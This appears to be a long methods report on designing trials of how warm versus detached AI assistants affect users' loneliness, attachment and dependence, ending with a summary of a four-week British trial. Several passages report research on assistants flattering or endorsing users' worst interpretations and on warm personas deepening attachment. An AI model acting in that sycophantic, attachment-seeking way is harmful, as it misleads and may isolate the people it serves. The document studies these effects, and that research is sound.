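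Participants may guess what a study is about and adjust their answers to help the researchers or to prove them wrong. A general suspicion that the study concerns the harms of AI would affect both groups about equally. But a participant whose assistant keeps expressing interest in their life, and who must say each Friday how sad they are that the week's conversations have ended, can easily work out that the study is about attachment. This would mostly affect the warm group, and it could raise or lower the attachment they report. Researchers can make the purpose less obvious by also asking about sleep and work, and can estimate how many participants guessed it by asking them at the end what they thought the study was about.

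Politeness would also bias answers, mainly in the warm group. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were polite to computers, and it feels ruder to give a low rating to a kind assistant than to a detached one. The bias should be largest in ratings of the assistant and small in answers about friends or sleep. It would probably be worst if the assistant asked the questions, so the questionnaire should be separate from the chat.

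Mood on the day adds noise to both groups' answers without favouring either group, unless people answer just after a conversation. In the British trial's last session, participants talked to the assistant and then completed the loneliness and wellbeing questionnaires. The warmer versions improved mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the colder ones, which could have made the warm group look better off. But participants also knew that the conversations were ending, which may have saddened the warm group more. It is not known which effect was larger. A later study could avoid both by sending the questionnaires a few days after the last conversation, before any new chat.

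People also misremember how long they spend on a device. Random errors would affect both groups equally, but people who enjoy a conversation may lose track of time, so the warm group might underestimate more. Logs solve this problem. Fang and colleagues asked participants to chat for at least five minutes a day, and the text group's logged average was 4.35 minutes. If asked, some of those participants might have reported five because that was the instruction.

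After several weeks with an endlessly patient assistant, a person may expect more of other people. Friends who take a day to answer a message might start to seem neglectful, and the person might report more loneliness even though those friends have not changed. This would happen mainly in the warm group. The increase is real if the person now wants more connection, since loneliness depends partly on how much connection people want, but it is an artefact if they have only changed what they mean by an answer such as "often". Researchers can ask participants at the end of the study to rate how lonely they were at the start and compare this with their original answer. Memory is also fallible, though, and counts of actual meetings are more helpful.

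Single items behave differently from full scales because they contain more random error, which reduces standardised effects in both groups:

observed d = true d × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If the true effect is 0.20, a scale with a reliability of 0.9 would show an effect of about 0.19, and a single item with a reliability of 0.5 would show about 0.14. A single item can also measure something unintended. The British trial's main measure of attachment was a single weekly item about sadness at parting. Agreement with it rose for every version of the assistant, chiefly in the final week, when the paid study was also ending, so some of the rise may have had little to do with the assistant. But the study's ending would have affected all groups, so it cannot easily explain why agreement rose more steeply with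 warmer versions.

Even full scales for the same concept can disagree. In one year-long survey, the result depended on which loneliness measure the researchers used. Changing a scale can also make its scores harder to compare. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 Chinese users of AI companions for *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, using six items adapted from the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The questions began with "how often", but the answer options ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Scores from this version are not comparable with ordinary UCLA scores.

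### Measuring what people do

Usage logs record when people talked to the assistant and for how long. In a trial that requires daily chats, the informative part is voluntary use, such as time beyond the required minimum, conversations at three in the morning, and visits after payments to participants stop. Time is a better unit than messages when the versions differ in format, so Fang and colleagues used it to compare voice with text. A log covers only one product, so it will not show whether participants with a detached assistant go elsewhere for comfort, as they may.

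Heavy use is also not the same as dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) points out that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing distress.

A choice gives better evidence of attachment when people have to give something up to make it. At the end of the British trial, participants read that the servers would be shut down and chose either to say goodbye to the assistant or to finish at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Those who chose to say goodbye had also reported much more sadness at parting, which suggests that the choice and the questionnaire partly measured the same thing. But people might also say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, so a test like this needs a comparison group that has barely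 used the assistant.

Money can serve as the cost instead. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (2026) describes a study of young adults in Bogotá in which using AI tools was, under some conditions, more rewarding than money. A lab could offer participants different sums to go without their assistant for a weekend. The smallest sum they accept shows how much they value it, but they may value it for help with spreadsheets as much as for company. Asking what they would miss helps separate these reasons.

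Short daily prompts are still self-reports, but people don't have to remember much to answer them. A message each evening could ask how many minutes the person spent with others face to face that day, and whether they cancelled or avoided any plans. The prompts may nudge everyone to socialise more, which would affect both groups equally. People who are out with friends may ignore the prompts, so researchers should compare response rates between the groups.

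Friends or relatives can report how often they have seen the participant and whether the person seems withdrawn. If they don't know which version of the assistant the participant has, their expectations about it can't bias their answers. But the loneliest participants, for whom displacement matters most, may have nobody to nominate. These reports can therefore confirm a result among participants who have someone to nominate, but they can't replace the other measures.

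### What automatic classifiers find in conversations

Conversations contain evidence that questionnaires do not capture, such as a user telling the assistant that it is the only one who listens. Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow and intrusive, so researchers use language models to label them.

OpenAI's EmoClassifiersV1 consists of 25 such classifiers, each a prompt that describes one emotional sign and asks a language model whether it is present. Five broad classifiers cover themes such as loneliness, vulnerability and possible dependence. The other twenty cover narrower signs, such as the user attributing human qualities to the assistant or either side using a pet name. A narrow classifier runs only on conversations that a related broad one has flagged. This saves computation, but conversations missed at the first stage are never checked for the narrower signs. If each stage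 caught 80% of real cases, the two together would catch 64%.

Rare behaviour creates a second difficulty. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 users are strongly attached, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would find 135 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged user in eight would be strongly attached. Such a classifier can still compare two groups if it makes the same errors in both:

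observed difference in rates = (share of real cases caught − share of other cases wrongly flagged) × true difference

With these figures, the observed difference would be 89% of the true one. Equal errors make an effect look smaller but do not create one.

A study of warmth cannot assume that a classifier's error rate is the same in the warm and detached groups. A classifier that reads both sides of the conversation may mistake the assistant's affection for the user's. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the warm group and 1% of the detached group, the study would show a gap of about two percentage points where none existed. Classifying only the user's messages reduces the problem but does not remove it, because people tend to adopt the tone of the other speaker, and an ironic reply or a line from a role play is easier to misread without the assistant's side. Researchers should have people label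 a sample from each group without knowing which version produced it, then calculate the classifier's error rates for each group.

### What users' ratings miss

Users' satisfaction may not reflect differences that trained readers detect. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or sought advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers then scored the replies for soothing, reframing and endorsing. If a newcomer at work complained that colleagues were leaving them out of lunch on purpose, a soothing reply would say how hurtful that must feel. A reframing reply might suggest that the colleagues didn't know the newcomer wanted to come. An endorsing reply would agree that the colleagues were being cruel.

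Two language models scored nearly 9,000 replies. For each of nine behaviours, they marked whether it was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the default assistant. The friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite.

The two models' scores agreed substantially with those of clinically trained raters, but ordinary readers missed much of the endorsement. By majority vote, they spotted it in 60% of the replies where both trained raters had found it. They also wrongly saw endorsement in 14% of the replies without it (a specificity of 86%). By the formula above, a true difference of 20 percentage points in endorsement would shrink to about 9 points in their judgements. They rated the different personas as similarly helpful and desirable.

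These readers were judging replies to other people's problems, and a person in distress might notice less or more. The experiment also covered only first replies and did not follow anyone to see whether endorsement made their situation worse. It does show that two assistants can score equally on a satisfaction survey even though one confirms users' worst interpretations much more often. A trial should therefore score endorsement from the transcripts.

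### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about what a high score on a dependence scale means. One group sees it as a sign of behavioural addiction, like problem gambling, and looks for symptoms such as preoccupation, withdrawal, conflict with other parts of life and relapse after trying to stop. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on an analysis of online posts by users who said they couldn't stop thinking about a chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit. One described chest pain when not chatting. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) suggests that chatbots might have this effect because they are easy to talk to and give a sustained impression of understanding.

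*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) argues that new technologies have often set off moral panics, and that habitual use is not an addiction. When it appeared, there were already at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. Some people will get addiction-like scores on such a questionnaire whether or not they have a disorder. The article reserves the label for cases with convincing evidence of impaired control and negative consequences. Posts by people who feel addicted suggest that such cases may exist, but don't show how common they are or whether the chatbot caused them.

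Lakhan starts from attachment instead. A person may feel close to an assistant, grieve when an update changes it, and still sleep, work and see friends as before. In Lakhan's view, concern should begin when someone repeatedly cannot adjust the relationship and suffers lasting distress or disruption. Researchers therefore need to measure separately the strength of the bond, the ability to pause or adapt it, and its consequences. Otherwise the research becomes circular, because a scale that already includes neglected friendships is bound to correlate with them.

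*AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (2026) offers partial support for measuring dependence. It found that people with higher dependence scores were less resilient, even after accounting for social anxiety, so the scores carry some information beyond anxiety. But the article cautions against automatically treating dependence as problematic use. Because it measured everything at one time, low resilience could just as well have led to the dependence.

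Existing data can't settle the matter, partly because researchers use the same words for different things. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that some treated addiction and dependence as synonyms while others contrasted them. Many measured something other than what they had defined. Most were surveys at a single point in time, and 20 of the 37 used college or university students.

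Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two ideas statistically. Three of their six dependence items concerned loss of control, and three concerned the relationship, such as feeling that the companion really understands the user. The estimated correlation between the two sets was 0.9998, which makes them indistinguishable. Attachment and loss of control may go together among committed users of companion apps, or people may have answered six similar items on one page in much the same way. One item combined a special attachment with a growing need for the companion to stay emotionally stable, so people could not agree with one part without the other.

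Including relationship items in a dependence score is a serious flaw in a trial of warmth. Developers design warm personas to make users feel understood. If feeling understood raises the score, the warm group will appear more dependent even if every member could stop using the assistant at any time. Researchers can report closeness, control over use and consequences separately, which avoids having to decide whether closeness counts as dependence. If warmth increases only closeness, the assistant has produced attachment. Failed attempts to cut down, followed by lost sleep or missed commitments, would be much better evidence of a problem.

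### A minimum set of outcomes

A trial of warm and detached assistants could cover these points without exhausting its participants:

- The UCLA-8 before and after, with an instruction to count only people. Loneliness is the main point of dispute, and the full scale is less noisy than a single question.
- Evening prompts about face-to-face time on a few days each week, plus the Lubben-6 at the start and at a later follow-up. Displacement could occur even if loneliness falls, and the prompts would detect it sooner than the Lubben-6.
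- The WHO-5 and the PHQ-4 before and after, at least a day after the last chat. People can become less lonely without becoming happier, and the PHQ-4 may reveal that some are getting worse.
- Separate short scores for closeness to the assistant, distress without it, failed attempts to cut down, and effects on sleep and commitments. A single total would count the intended effect of warmth as harm.
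- Logged voluntary use and one costly choice, such as payment for a weekend without the assistant. Neither depends on memory, and politeness is unlikely to affect what someone does when money is at stake.
- Transcript scores for endorsement and for signs of attachment in the user's own messages, with human checks in both groups. Users' own ratings often miss endorsement.

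## Choosing the comparison, the length and the number of participants

Suppose the newcomer's loneliness score falls by two points after a month with a warm assistant. People who have just moved tend to make friends, and people who join a study while feeling unusually low tend to recover, so the score might have fallen anyway. Researchers need a second group to estimate what would have happened without the warm assistant, and their choice of group determines which question they can answer.

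### What each control group can show

| Control group | What the comparison estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A detached version | What warmth adds | A difference could mean that warmth helps or that coldness hurts |
| No chatbot | What using an assistant adds | The sessions also bring a routine and time to think |
| A private diary | How much of the benefit comes from reflection alone | Writing to nobody may be dull, so people may do less of it |
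| Another person | What people lose if an assistant replaces human company | The result depends on who the other person is |
| A break for existing users | What habitual use does | Only people willing to stop take part |

The natural control for a warm assistant is a detached one, but a study works better with a third, ordinary version between them. In their three-week sycophancy trial, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming assistant with a neutral one and with one that challenged users. If they had used only the challenging version as a comparison, they could not have separated the effect of being affirmed from the effect of not being challenged. A trial that compares only warm and detached versions has the same problem. If the warm and ordinary versions leave people equally lonely and the detached one leaves them lonelier, the developer has a reason to avoid detachment but no reason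 to add warmth.

The same trial had a group with no AI, whose members completed only the first and last surveys. The other groups spent 12 sessions thinking about their personal problems, which might help or harm them whatever the assistant replied. A group that wrote about their problems in a diary would do the same thinking without the assistant's replies. Participants without a chatbot also know they are missing something, whereas those given a warm or detached version need not know that another exists.

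If the study compares the assistant with a human partner, the researchers have to decide whom the assistant might replace. A comparison with a stranger shows what users would lose if the assistant replaced strangers, but not much about the effect of replacing an old friend. Without the assistant, some users would probably watch television rather than talk to anyone.

Trials that give people a chatbot for the first time can study only new users, who are becoming scarce. Experiments that ask people to stop using AI for a while can study established users. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* recruited people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so the most attached users may not have taken part. The control group also gave up AI, but only for one day, which made the study's purpose harder to guess and was meant to keep dropout similar across groups.

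Researchers can compare these groups only if they randomly assign people to all of them. Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people talked to the assistant once. They recruited both samples from the same pool but did not randomise people between the two studies, so they treat differences between one conversation and a month of conversations as only suggestive.

### Fixed sessions or free use

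Both the British trial, with 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, and the sycophancy trial, with 7 to 20 turns per session, largely fixed how much people talked. Fixing the amount isolates the assistant's manner. It also suppresses any effect that works through people chatting more, which is the route that the displacement theory predicts. When people can chat as much as they like, the effect has two parts:

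total effect = effect of warmth at equal use + (extra minutes × effect of each minute)

For example, suppose that warmth lowers loneliness by 0.05 SD among people who chat for the same amount of time, but also leads people to chat for 20 minutes more a day. Suppose that every 10 extra minutes raise loneliness by 0.04 SD because they replace time with friends. The total effect is −0.05 + 0.08, or +0.03 SD. A trial with fixed sessions would find a small benefit, while a product with the same persona would make its users slightly lonelier.

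In a free-use trial, the treatment affects how long people use the assistant, so the analysis must not adjust for minutes of use. Adjusting would remove the part of the effect that comes through use, and it would also make the groups less comparable. Someone who talks to a detached assistant for an hour a night is probably unusually lonely, whereas someone who talks to a warm one for an hour may be quite ordinary. Comparing people with equal minutes would therefore compare very lonely people in the detached group with average people in the warm group, which would make the warm version look better than it is.

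A trial can estimate both parts by also randomising the schedule, so that half of each group has a daily limit and half does not. If warmth does more harm in the unlimited half, the extra chatting is the likely reason. This design needs many more participants because it has to estimate the difference between two effects.

### Keeping people in the groups they were assigned to

Some participants will find a warm assistant cloying and stop using it in the first week. If the researchers exclude them, the warm group will consist of people who like warmth, while the detached group will still contain people who don't. The main analysis should therefore compare everyone by assigned group, whether or not they kept using the assistant, which is called intention-to-treat analysis.

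Participants who never open the chatbot dilute the measured effect. If a study compares a chatbot group with a group that has no chatbot, 20% of the chatbot group never open it, and the effect on the rest is 0.10 SD, the difference between the groups will be 0.08 SD. Dividing 0.08 by 0.8 recovers the effect on users, provided that being offered the chatbot didn't affect the people who never opened it. This correction doesn't work when comparing warm and detached versions, because different people may abandon each one.

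Participants' use of other assistants is a harder problem. If people in the detached group talk to ChatGPT about their troubles, the two groups' experiences become more alike and the measured effect shrinks. Researchers should not exclude these people or adjust for their use of other assistants, since the detached assistant may have caused it. They should report that use in each group as an outcome.

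The assigned-group result then shows what happens if one company changes its own assistant while the others remain available. A regulator considering a rule for every company needs a trial that restricts side use equally in both groups. Restricting side use is difficult even with good tools. In the break experiment, a browser extension blocked 36 AI services and could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device. Even so, 19% of those who finished the two-week break had not fully kept to it, and the extension would not have detected use of a different company's app on a phone.

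### How many people

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two equal groups, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised effect, 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

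Adjusting for participants' scores from before the trial reduces the number of people the study needs. People who start out lonely usually end up lonely too, and the adjustment removes this predictable part of the variation in final scores. If the first and last scores have a correlation of r, the study needs 1 − r² times as many people as it would without the adjustment. With r = 0.8, that is 36% as many.

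| Effect (SD) | No adjustment | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 | 294 | 141 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,177 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 4,710 | 2,260 |

These are numbers per group at the end of the trial. If a fifth of participants are likely to leave, the researchers should divide them by 0.8, which turns 1,570 into about 1,960.

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for a long study. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, calculated 464 such correlations from 20 health trials. They averaged 0.50, half lay between 0.41 and 0.60, and they tended to fall as the gap between measurements grew. For a single month in a general population, 0.8 may be about right. A rough calculation from the British trial's numbers of participants and the width of the interval around its social-health result gives a correlation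 near that. But if a team planning a year-long trial assumes 0.8, recruits 565 people per group, and then finds a correlation of 0.5, its chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD is 49% instead of 80%.

Existing studies were mostly designed to detect larger effects than they found. The break experiment had a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but its estimate for loneliness was 0.10 SD. Repeated surveys made that estimate precise enough to be statistically significant. But if the true effect is 0.10 SD, an identical experiment would fail to find a significant effect about four times in ten. Significant results from studies like this also tend to overstate the effect, because an estimate that is too high by chance is more likely to be significant.

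### Why subgroups need far more people

Whether warmth affects lonely people differently may matter more than its average effect. To measure the difference, researchers have to estimate the effect separately in the lonelier and less lonely halves of the sample and subtract one estimate from the other. The variance of the result (the square of its standard error) is four times that of the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many. With r = 0.8, a trial needs about 1,130 people in total to detect an average effect of 0.10 SD, and about 18,000 to detect a 0.05 SD difference in the effect between lonelier and less lonely people.

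The study needs even more participants when the subgroup is small. If only a tenth of participants are very lonely, the multiplier rises from four to eleven, so it helps to recruit very lonely people until they make up about half the sample.

A common mistake is to conclude that an effect differs between lonelier and less lonely participants because it is significant only in the lonelier half. The two estimates may be almost equal, with one just reaching the significance threshold and the other just missing it. Reading much into the absence of a subgroup difference is also a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues found that neither the strength of participants' social networks nor their agreeableness changed the main effects of sycophancy. But with about 340 people per group, the effects in the better and worse connected halves would have had to differ by around 0.4 SD for the study to have an 80%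 chance of detecting the difference.

### Telling no effect from too few people

A non-significant result can mean that warmth has too little effect to matter, or that the trial was too small to tell. An equivalence test separates these possibilities. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, researchers first choose bounds within which an effect would be too small to matter. They then test separately whether they can reject an effect above the upper bound and one below the lower bound. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect is negligible. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds.

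The 90% interval for the British trial's near-zero effect on social health runs from about −0.01 to 0.09 SD. The effect would count as negligible with bounds of ±0.10, but the result would be inconclusive with bounds of ±0.05, since the interval includes both zero and effects large enough to matter. Because the conclusion depends on the bounds, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing them in advance.

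There is no universal rule for choosing the bounds within which an effect counts as negligible. One approach is to consider what an average effect would mean across a large population. Suppose that 10% of users score above some threshold for severe loneliness, that scores follow a bell curve, and that a persona makes everyone 0.05 SD lonelier. The share above the threshold would rise to about 10.9%, or 90,000 more people for every 10 million users. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reasonably decide that 0.05 SD is too large to ignore, even though no individual would notice it. The bounds need not be symmetrical, and a company might set a tighter limit on a rise in loneliness than on a fall.

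Showing that an effect is negligible, meaning smaller than a chosen bound, takes slightly more people than detecting an effect the size of that bound. With bounds of ±0.10, 80% power and no baseline adjustment, each group needs about 1,710 people if the true effect is exactly zero. If the true effect is 0.04, it lies 0.06 from the upper bound, and the number doubles to about 3,440.

With very large samples, a result can be statistically significant but negligible. An effect of 0.03 SD with a 90% interval from 0.01 to 0.05 is probably real, but too small to matter if the bounds are ±0.10.

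### How long the trial should last

Effects change as people get used to an assistant. Some of the early difference may be novelty, a response to anything new that fades with time. Habituation is a declining response to the same repeated stimulus, such as a nightly expression of sympathy. Novelty and habituation are hard to tell apart in practice. In the British trial, ratings of how engaging the warmer versions were fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued, the 4-point gap left at the twentieth session would have closed about two weeks later, after which people might even have preferred the colder versions. The ratings could equally have levelled off, and a four-week trial is too short to show which would have happened.

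Technology companies have more experience with this than psychologists, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. They agreed that an effect often changes in size over time but rarely in direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

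The exceptions are more relevant to warmth than the rule is. Reversals were more common when companies changed the quality of content. Facebook, for instance, switched off its clickbait filters for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Warmth that comes with flattery and agreement may follow the same pattern, since it pleases people immediately and its harms accumulate. The comparison is imperfect because the platforms measured activity, not loneliness.

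The workshop also gives a rough idea of how slowly habits respond. On social media, the effect of a change in content ranking on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the rest followed the same curve, the share of the final effect visible after t months would be

share = 1 − (1/2)^t

A one-month trial would measure 50% of it, a three-month trial 88% and a six-month trial 98%. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for loneliness. Friendships probably fade more slowly than browsing habits, so the main measurement should come at three months at the earliest, with a smaller group continuing for a year.

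Companies replace their models every few months, so the assistant will change during a year-long trial, and an update could alter both versions or only one. Researchers can freeze the model, which keeps updates from affecting the comparison but leaves participants with an outdated product. Or they can update both versions together and repeat the manipulation check each time. The trial then measures the effect of a warm policy over a year rather than the effect of one particular model. If researchers recruit throughout the year, participants won't all finish at Christmas, when levels of loneliness may be unusual.

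Follow-up should continue after access ends. If the warm group's loneliness returns to the detached group's level within two weeks, the assistant provided relief only while people used it. If it rises above that level, the warm group may miss the assistant or have lost contact with friends in the meantime. Researchers also need data on what people did next to interpret the follow-up. In the break experiment, the two-week group still reported using AI less two weeks after the break ended, so a lasting difference in loneliness could reflect either the break or the continued lower use.

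### When participants leave

Dropout biases the comparison when the people who leave differ from those who stay, as they usually do. Suppose that 10% of the warm group and 20% of the detached group drop out, and that the extra leavers are 0.5 SD lonelier than those who stay. The detached group will then look about 0.06 SD less lonely than it is, a bias as large as the effects these trials are designed to detect. Equal dropout rates can also mislead if the warm version drives away people who dislike gushing and the detached version drives away the loneliest.

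Dropout varied across the existing trials. In the British trial, 91% of those who started treatment finished, and this rate did not differ between versions. In the break experiment, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71, which may explain the difference.

Statistical methods can partly correct for dropout. The break experiment and the sycophancy trial both used full-information maximum likelihood, which draws on each person's earlier answers so that incomplete records can be included. Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to participants who resemble those who left. Both methods assume that, among people with the same recorded history, those who left would have scored like those who stayed. That assumption fails if someone leaves because of a bad week that no survey captured.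 A useful check is to assume progressively worse scores for the people who left one group and report how bad those scores would have to be to overturn the result.

It is better to prevent dropout. Researchers should pay both groups equally and keep sending questionnaires to people who have stopped chatting with the assistant, because they can still take part in the study.

### Predicting a year from a month

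Few developers will wait a year before releasing a model. Economists face a similar delay when they want to know how a training scheme affects people's careers, and Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to combine several early measures into a forecast. It requires a separate set of data, such as a year-long survey, that contains both the early measures and the final outcome. The method has three steps:

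1. In the survey, model how loneliness at one year depends on the measures at one month and on people's starting characteristics.
2. Apply the model to each participant in the trial to predict their loneliness at one year. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average prediction in the warm and detached groups.

In symbols, with Y for loneliness at one year, S for the one-month measures and X for the starting characteristics,

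index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

estimated effect = average index in the warm group − average index in the detached group

Suppose the survey gives an index of 0.6 × loneliness − 0.2 × time with friends, both measured at one month in SD units. If warmth lowers one-month loneliness by 0.10 and time with friends by 0.05, the predicted effect on loneliness after a year is 0.6 × (−0.10) − 0.2 × (−0.05), or −0.05 SD.

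The forecast is valid under three assumptions. Assignment in the trial must be random or as good as random, and the relation between early measures and the final outcome must be the same in the survey as in the trial. The third assumption, called surrogacy, is that once we know a person's early measures and starting characteristics, knowing which version of the assistant they had does not help predict their final outcome.

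Warmth could easily violate surrogacy. In a survey, people who are less lonely at one month mostly have better company, which tends to last. People in the warm group may be less lonely because of a nightly conversation that they are starting to enjoy less, so the same score would predict a different later outcome for them. If the relief disappeared entirely by the end of the year, the first term in the example would be zero, and the predicted fall of 0.05 SD would become a rise of 0.01 SD. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising, where clicks predict purchases when the adverts are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without raising interest in the product.

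A second violation arises because users keep the persona after the early measurements. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change to a service continues to affect people in ways that cannot show up in the first month. For example, a warm assistant might slowly raise what users expect of their friends.

Hidden causes are a third source of error. An outgoing temperament makes people less lonely both now and in a year, so the survey will overstate how much a change in present loneliness affects future loneliness. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such confounding can even make an intervention look beneficial in the short run when it is harmful in the long run.

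The method has had some success elsewhere. Athey and colleagues used the first six quarters of data from a Californian job-training experiment to recover the programme's effect on employment over nine years. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the index on nine development trials with outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average. An error of that size would be tolerable when estimating the effect of a large cash grant, but it could hide or reverse the likely effect of an assistant's manner. The index's standard errors were also about half the size of those from the actual outcomes, so a wrong forecast can look very precise.

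A lab can make the assumption more plausible by choosing early measures close to the suspected mechanism, such as time spent with other people, closeness to the assistant, and loneliness measured without counting assistants as company. It should also keep a random subset of each group in the trial for a full year. There it can check whether the assigned version still predicts loneliness at one year among people with the same one-month measures. If it does, the index is missing something, though a small subset might not reveal this. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing fully replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking forecasts.

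### Many outcomes and a plan made in advance

If warmth has no effect, a trial that tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level still has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05 ÷ m, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ m, and accepts the results with the k smallest p-values.

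If four outcomes have p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.300, only the first is significant under Holm's method, because 0.020 exceeds 0.05 ÷ 3. The first three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits a few main outcomes on which a release decision depends, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a longer list of possible effects to investigate further.

Correcting for multiple outcomes also means recruiting more participants. Dividing the 5% significance level equally among four main outcomes increases the required sample by about 42%, so it is better to choose one or two. How researchers group their outcomes can determine whether a close result is significant. The break experiment's team registered loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses and did not correct for testing both. The p-value for loneliness was 0.028, which would narrowly miss Holm's threshold of 0.025 for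 two outcomes. A one-sided test would have met that threshold, and it would also have been defensible because the team had predicted the direction of the effect.

Researchers can settle such questions by preregistering the trial, which means publishing the plan before they see the results. For a warmth trial, the plan should name the main outcome and when it will be measured, the groups to compare, the equivalence bounds, the few subgroups of interest, and how to handle participants who leave or use other assistants. It should also say which findings would be exploratory. Ibrahim and colleagues listed satisfaction with real-world social interactions as exploratory in their plan, so the fall they found in the sycophantic group needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

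When a plan has to change, readers can judge the change only if they can see what difference it made. Kirk and colleagues regrouped their outcomes after registering them, then reran the corrections with the original groups and found the same pattern.

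## The four-week British trial that varied warmth in steps

The trial that Kirk and colleagues ran between April and June 2025 is the most direct test so far of how a warm assistant affects its users. They gave British adults an assistant at one of five levels of warmth and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. People with the warmer versions became more attached to the assistant and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health ended up about the same as that of people with the colder versions.

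Kirk and colleagues posted the paper on 1 December 2025, and a revised version was online by February 2026. The main conclusions did not change, but several estimates did, including those for wellbeing and signs of dependency.

### What the participants did

The team recruited 2,028 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation with the assistant. The team randomly assigned how warm the assistant was, what the conversations were about and whether the assistant remembered earlier ones. Between 394 and 402 people received each of the five warmth settings, which ran from λ = −1 (coldest) to λ = +1 (warmest), with the unmodified model at 0.

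About half the participants discussed their own lives, choosing from a menu of 25 topics on health, career and relationships. The others debated British policy questions drawn from opinion polls, with the assistant arguing in favour of each proposal. Independently of topic, half the participants had an assistant that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the other half had one that started afresh every day. This design let the team use the whole sample to estimate each of the effects of warmth, topic and memory.

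Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes, so someone who took part every weekday spent 100 to 200 minutes chatting over the month. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the assistant was. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. The weekly programme also included discussions of moral dilemmas, a donation to charity and participants' willingness to continue with the study. Discussing whether to continue might have made some people feel that the assistant wanted them back, which could have raised their attachment scores.

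The separate group of 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and received a follow-up survey five weeks later, which 86.5% completed. The trial randomized warmth, topic and memory within this group too, but it did not randomize who had one session and who had a month of sessions.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people kept wanting the assistant while liking it less. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the assistant was, and wanting mainly by how sad participants were each Friday that the week's conversations were over.

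Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, because a person can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to book another. Participants also reported how likely they were to seek companionship, social contact or emotional support from AI in future. This is a closer measure of wanting, although people do not always act on their intentions.

The table gives the average for the two warm settings minus the average for the two cold ones. All answers were on scales from 0 to 100.

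| Outcome | When measured | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is engaging | Every session | +7.4 |
| Assistant is likeable | Every session | +5.4 |
| Assistant is helpful | Every session | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | Weekly | +6.0 |
| Feels understood by the assistant and connected to it | Weekly | +10.3 |
| Relies on the assistant | Weekly | +2.7 |
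| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | Weekly | +2.5 |
| Sees the assistant as a friend rather than a tool | Weekly | +14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | Before and after | +5.8 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | At the end | +11.0 |
| AI assistants really are conscious | At the end | +4.9 |

Participants found the warm versions of the assistant more engaging but no more helpful. The warm versions' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable over the month, so participants had not simply become harsher in all their ratings.

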